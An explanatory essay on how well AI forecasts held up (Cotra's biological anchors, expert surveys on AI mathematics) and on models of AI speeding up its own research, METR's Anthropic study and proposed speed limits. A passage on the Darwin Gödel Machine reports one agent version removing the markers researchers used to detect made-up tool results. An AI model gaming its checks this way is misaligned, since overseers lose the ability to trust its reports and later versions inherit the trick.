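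Koza expected people to run the same kind of search, starting from random candidates, on faster machines. More computing power did contribute to the surge that began in 2025, but laboratories used it to train language models on human writing. Searches that use these models need far fewer candidates than Koza's did.

Koza also listed the kinds of problem that should suit evolutionary methods, such as those where an approximate answer will do, small improvements are valuable and a good simulator exists. AlphaEvolve's packing records and its scheduling rule for Google's data centers fit this description well. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't, because an approximate proof has very little value and no simulator can score one.

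### How Cotra turned computing power into a date

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also started from the growth of computing power, but used it to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI (*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, 2020). By this she meant AI that would raise world economic growth from around 3 percent a year to around 30 percent. She estimated how much computation the training would need and how fast the supply was growing, then worked out when the supply would be large enough.

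Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra used biology as a guide. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Her lowest anchor, a human lifetime, assumed a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach its peak, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more examples than children do, and still gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built such a system already.

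She gave about 65 percent of the weight to estimates based on a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain:

training FLOP = F · H · K · P^α

F is the computation for each second of the network's experience, and H is how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether a decision was good. P is the number of adjustable values in the network. K and α come from experiments on existing systems and determine how many periods of experience, each of length H, a network with P adjustable values needs. H was the most uncertain. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and going from a second to a year multiplies the total computation by about 30 million. Her median estimates therefore ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

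The highest anchor, with a weight of about 10 percent, treats natural selection as one enormous evolutionary search. Cotra added up the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons:

- About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since those animals appeared, some 600 million years ago.
- At any moment about 10²¹ animals were alive, with the average one as simple as a nematode worm.
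- A worm's nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP a second, so all of them together performed 10²⁵.

The total is 10¹⁶ · 10²⁵, or 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra thought people could design a more efficient search than natural selection, which would take less computation than this. Animal populations grew as large as their habitat could feed, which was probably far larger than the search needed, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She also pointed to AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, as much computation as all those nervous systems performed in a hundredth of a second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

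Some critics objected that 10⁴¹ is too low to be an upper limit, because selection acts on whole organisms in an environment, and simulating all of that would take vastly more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

### What the retrospectives found

Cotra's weighted mixture gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2053. It is too early to score that forecast, but people can check its inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. She was far off on algorithmic progress, which is how much less computation researchers need each year to train an equally good model. She estimated a gain of 30 percent a year, but it was later measured at 200 percent.

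Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing (the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently people use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective computing of 2020, getting there takes about 22 years (12 / log₁₀ 3.6) at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Cotra's full model lets growth slow down as spending reaches its limits, but the effect is similar. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

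Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear benchmark. The adjustment increased the error, but 68 percent would also have been much too low. Later research showed that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow for tasks that have become easy, as matching AlexNet had.

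Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about AI, criticized the forecast long before these measurements. He rejected the whole method because he expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that the argument didn't depend on deep learning being the winning technique. No new paradigm has arrived, and progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective computing, so Cotra's framework has done better than her date. But Yudkowsky was right that 2053 was probably too late.

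Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the more useful criticism that Cotra's model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have allowed for a range. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten also debated whether social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast. One suggested that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that she had little choice, because she had used practically the only study available. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update moved her date to 2040 through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The update shows that the model could be adjusted in several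 ways, but it doesn't show that anyone did so to get a respectable date.

### What people expected of AI in mathematics

In 2000 Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would transform research in pure mathematics during the coming century. His prediction came true more than 70 years early, but such a distant deadline is a weak test of how well a forecaster judges the pace of progress.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers when there will be a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The date moved earlier every time. Well-judged forecasts should move in both directions, so this suggests that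 the researchers kept underestimating the pace.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automated, the forecast was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. Also, only about 10 percent of those invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

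The December 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a similar question, answered by users of a forecasting website. The median of their 17 forecasts was December 2035. The question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it is still open, and slow peer review could make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

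Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a much closer forecast. In January 2025 he said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need another year or year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier-Stokes, and OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it 20 months after his forecast.

Mathematicians who followed AI closely were still cautious at the start of 2026. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI in January that the hardest problems AI could solve were about as difficult as the easier or middling questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He made several predictions:

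- There was roughly a 25 percent chance, or slightly more, that by early 2030 AI could regularly produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* for about $100,000 each.
- AI working autonomously would solve no Millennium problem in the next ten years, and at most one would be solved by anyone.
- The Riemann hypothesis had about a 15 percent chance of a proof in the same period.

The solution to Navier-Stokes came eight months later and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten months later. djbinder describes the Riemann proof as the work of Levent Alpöge with internal Claude models, so it may not count as autonomous. But Litt had expected at most one Millennium Prize problem to be solved by 2036, whether by humans or AI.

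Litt had been cautious because he had not seen AI make an interesting new definition, build a theory or show taste in choosing questions. He also thought that mathematicians need months to get to know a new object, and that a model could do this only if its developers retrained it. These were fair observations about the systems of the time. Either the models acquired such abilities within the year or the famous problems required them less than he thought. The proofs are so long that mathematicians may need a while to work out which explanation is right.

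He was more perceptive about problems that mainly lacked attention. His example was an old question about the symmetry group M23, which he was sure a "Manhattan Project" could answer. In August, Epoch AI credited people using AI with solving a problem about that group.

In February the Fields medalist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" from AI in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. By July another Fields medalist, Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, was "quite confident" that AI would very soon be robustly superhuman at what mathematicians do. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and a fair number seemed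 to expect AI to keep complementing people.

In December 2025, Terence Tao predicted that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, and this came true in less than a year. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems for the October release. The results still shocked some mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

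### Who came closest

Todd, a writer who had published his own AI forecasts in 2025, scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

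The table covers a longer period and includes forecasts that missed in both directions.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koza, 2010 | A growing flow of results from genetic programming | More results, but mostly from language models | Too vague to measure |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Computers replace radiologists within five years | Radiologists still at work after ten | Too fast by over five years |
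| Cotra, 2020 | Effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold | Too slow by a factor of three each year |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow by about 28 years |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium solution in 12 to 18 months | 20 months | Too fast by about two months |
| *AI 2027* scenario, 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low by about 40% |
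| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low by 62 points |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low by 30 points, a year early |
| Daniel Litt, January 2026 | No Millennium problem solved by AI alone before 2036 | September 2026 | Too slow by over nine years |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was about Epoch AI's original benchmark, whose problems have known answers, not its list of open problems. He didn't expect a score of 97 percent until 2030, but models came close to that score more than three years early. Most other forecasters expected even less progress than Todd did.

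He gives two main reasons for his mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the slower trend and the faster one. He had also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. At the low end of a benchmark, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles four times reaches 32 percent, but a forecaster who adds two points each time expects 10.

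Todd had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Such forecasts are commonly marked with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Todd's estimate scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, and Litt's 15 percent for the Riemann hypothesis scores 0.72.

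One bad score proves little, because an event given a 15 percent chance should happen about one time in seven. The two forecasts aren't independent evidence either, since the same unexpected jump in ability made both score badly. The stronger evidence against the forecasters is that so many of their errors about technical progress were in the same direction. By contrast, a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

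### Forecasts that were too fast

Hinton now calls his prediction about radiologists "way early". In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says that cheaper readings led hospitals to perform more scans, so they still needed the staff. He had also based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted images. He estimates that regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so he was closer to right about the technology than about the job.

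AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled forecasts as misses, including his. The other three misses are that AI would write 90 percent of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The website picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. This may explain why its result looks like the opposite of Todd's.

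Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as the *AI 2027* scenario described, but that the scenario underestimated company revenue. Todd himself may have overestimated it. His median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters had expected those two companies to reach $90 billion by December.

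Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania therefore distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very quickly, which has held up, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which so far has not.

In mathematics this gap hardly matters to a forecaster, because a correct proof is already the result. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes that models can also learn from their mistakes in mathematics, because answers are right or wrong. Five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55 percent on a school arithmetic test, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12.

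Practical use takes longer, even when the mathematics is finished. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 October results, although he expects some once people understand the ideas. Forecasts for drugs and materials must also allow for testing. Testing rentosertib took far longer than designing it, so a treatment date predicted from the speed of the search would have been years too early.

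## Does the record support models in which AI speeds up its own research?

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, progress could reinforce itself, because better systems would help make the next ones better still. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme version of this an "intelligence explosion". In *New report*, which introduces his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A developer can use computing power and better algorithms to do more thinking, then use that thinking to improve the algorithms further. Yudkowsky asked whether this process dies out or grows explosively. He wanted people on each side of the debate to write down the curve of returns they had in mind, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out.

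### One number for the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reduces the question to a single number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. When quality doubles, AI can do twice as much useful thinking on the same hardware, because it either needs less computing power or is more capable. The model begins when AI can do every part of the research, and it keeps the hardware fixed.

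Suppose one copy of such an AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient. The same computers can then run two copies, and after another doubling they can run four. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, because the AI finds the easiest ideas first. The table shows three versions of what happens next.

| Doubling | Copies at work | r = 0.63 | r = 1 | r = 1.7 |
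| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

When r is 0.63, the number of papers needed triples at each step while the number of copies only doubles, so progress slows. When r is 1.7, the number of papers needed grows by only half, so progress accelerates. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

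The times in the last column add up to eight months, after which the software would be infinitely good. That is impossible, so r has to fall as the software approaches the limits of the hardware. Forethought accepts this but sees no good reason why those limits should be only slightly above human ability.

Nobody can yet measure r for an AI that does all its own research, so Forethought relies on the record of human researchers. Epoch AI compared improvements in several kinds of software with growth in the number of people working on them. Its central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard planning problem), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, and the uncertainty range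 for that estimate is 0.8 to 2.4.

Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 4, because Epoch AI's figures leave out new abilities and some improvements that multiply together. It lowers the estimate again, to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing. These adjustments are judgments, and each is large enough to turn a slowdown into an explosion or the reverse. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.5, the next two take two months and four months. If r is 2, the infinite series of doublings takes 3.4 months. The estimate is a good reason to take an explosion seriously, but a government can't use it to predict which of these will happen.

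### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that progress in many fields takes more and more researchers. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

These figures imply a high r, although they may seem to suggest a low one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, while effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, assuming that total effort grew as fast as yearly effort. This agrees with Davidson's estimates, which Forethought cites, of about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware in general.

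Ideas for better chips got much harder to find, but the reason chip progress didn't accelerate is that chip companies had to hire and train their researchers. An r above 1 causes acceleration only if the research also supplies more researchers, as it would if the researchers were AI systems.

For the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which suggests an r below 1. So the finding by Bloom and colleagues is compatible with either outcome, and the answer depends on whether AI software behaves more like chips or like the whole economy.

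Yudkowsky's paper suggests another reply, that adding people is an inefficient way to add intelligence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. If large groups waste most of their ability like this, a fall in progress per researcher is weak evidence about what a smarter researcher could do. But the reply doesn't help much with Forethought's toy example, because there only the number of AI copies grows, and thousands of copies might also duplicate each other's work.

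### Why counts of discoveries don't measure r

Neither Koza's results nor VibeMathed's count of AI contributions to mathematics provides an estimate of r. Koza's available computing power doubled about ten times while his results doubled fewer than three times, which would give an r of about 0.26 if the ratio were treated as an estimate. VibeMathed's count doubled every 43 days, which could suggest an explosion if it were treated the same way.

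One problem is that r measures how good AI software is, and doubling the number of circuits or theorems doesn't make any software twice as good. The research effort is also unknown, because most failed attempts go unreported. The main problem is that most of these discoveries don't improve the search, just as finding Campbell's filter didn't make Koza's next run faster.

The October result on 3-SAT is a major theorem in one of the few fields where Epoch AI has estimated r. But that estimate is about how efficiently programs solve puzzles, and the theorem may not make them any faster in practice.

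The record is more useful for judging which parts of AI research a search could speed up. Searches have done best when a computer could test each candidate quickly and reliably, as it can when the goal is to make an existing routine run faster. Testing whether a new training method works at full scale is often slow, because training the most powerful systems can occupy a large data center for months.

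### Search that improves AI

AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the model family it runs on, by 1 percent, which is a small example of AI speeding up its own development. Halving the training time would take 69 such savings, compounded. Forethought estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. At that rate, ordinary progress produces a 1 percent saving in less than three days.

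Later results are more substantial. In 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reported that Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small store of fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, but Google's engineers have probably left much less room for improvement in Gemini. Better chips also can't help until a factory has made them, so that feedback loop is far slower than one in software.

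In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a coding agent that edits its own code. They kept an archive of working versions and scored each on how well it fixed faults in real software. Over 80 rounds, the share of faults that the best version fixed rose from 20 to 50 percent. The gains were smaller when the original agent wrote all the edits, which suggests that better versions were also better at making improvements.

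However, the agent could change only its tools and instructions, not the underlying language model, so the experiment left out the most expensive part of AI research, training a better model. One version also cheated by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up tool results. This familiar problem of a weak evaluator is worse in a system that builds its successors, because later versions can inherit the trick.

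### What METR found at Anthropic

In fall 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finished an 11-week study of research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's main finding was that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, although AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

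*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and at 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

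Outsiders can't do much to resolve this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take the 80 percent largely on trust.

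The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's figure isn't an estimate of r, because it doesn't show how much research effort AI added. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR considers these quick polls very weak evidence. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code output is at least measured, but research progress doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to it.

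### When only part of the work gets faster

Even a true 12-fold gain for each researcher wouldn't make the company 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 55 days of thinking and coding followed by 45 days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, that part takes 5.5 days and the whole project takes 50.5. The project is only about twice as fast. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, then

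overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Even if thinking and coding took no time, the 45 days of experiments would remain, so the project could be at most 2.2 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a more flexible formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 · computing^0.45

Labor includes the work of people and AI, and computing means the computing power researchers use for experiments. With this formula, more labor can partly make up for a shortage of computing, for instance by choosing better experiments. The two assumptions soon give very different answers.

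| Speedup of thinking and coding | Overall, if experiments always take 45 days | Overall, by Greenblatt's formula with fixed computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 12 times | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 12.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 45 times |

METR's measurement of 1.9 looks close to the middle column if the staff's figure of 12 is right. But it fits Greenblatt's formula equally well if AI multiplied labor by 3.2, so the measurement doesn't show which assumption is better.

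Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around the delay. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training runs could also become shorter. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, a run could take a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain for training a larger model. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would keep working for several generations of models with the hardware fixed.

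Tadepalli uses the formula to argue that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments, and that extra computing accounts for some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models as the cause, but that finding doesn't cover computing for experiments. The argument depends on how much Anthropic expanded its computing for experiments, and Tadepalli infers that expansion from the incentive.

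The same arithmetic applies to research outside AI. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster but each test takes as long as before, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested hypotheses pile up, as the unreviewed proofs in mathematics have.

### How long should a new model wait?

These estimates now matter for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without people. He still opposes a general pause. One proposed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*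 (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could lengthen over time.

A waiting period limits how many model generations a year can each help build the next. The maximum is four with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. If r is well below 1, doublings soon take so long that the wait makes little difference. If r is above 1, the wait could become the main limit on progress, though an imperfect one, because it doesn't restrict how much each generation improves, and older models can keep working in the meantime.

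According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of AI research until October, when the company was finishing or had finished the third. A 14-day wait would have ended by mid-August.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days inadequate. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 90 days would total almost a year and a half.

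The estimates also affect what a law should limit. Tadepalli argues that his result favors restricting computing for research. In Forethought's model, such restrictions are weaker because software progress lets a company do more with the same hardware. Forethought suggests agreeing on a maximum pace, such as five times the recent rate, which companies wouldn't exceed without specific safeguards.

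Such a rule needs a reliable measurement, and even a lower threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's methods gave estimates of the acceleration ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a legal limit of twice the earlier pace would have applied to Anthropic under some methods but not others.
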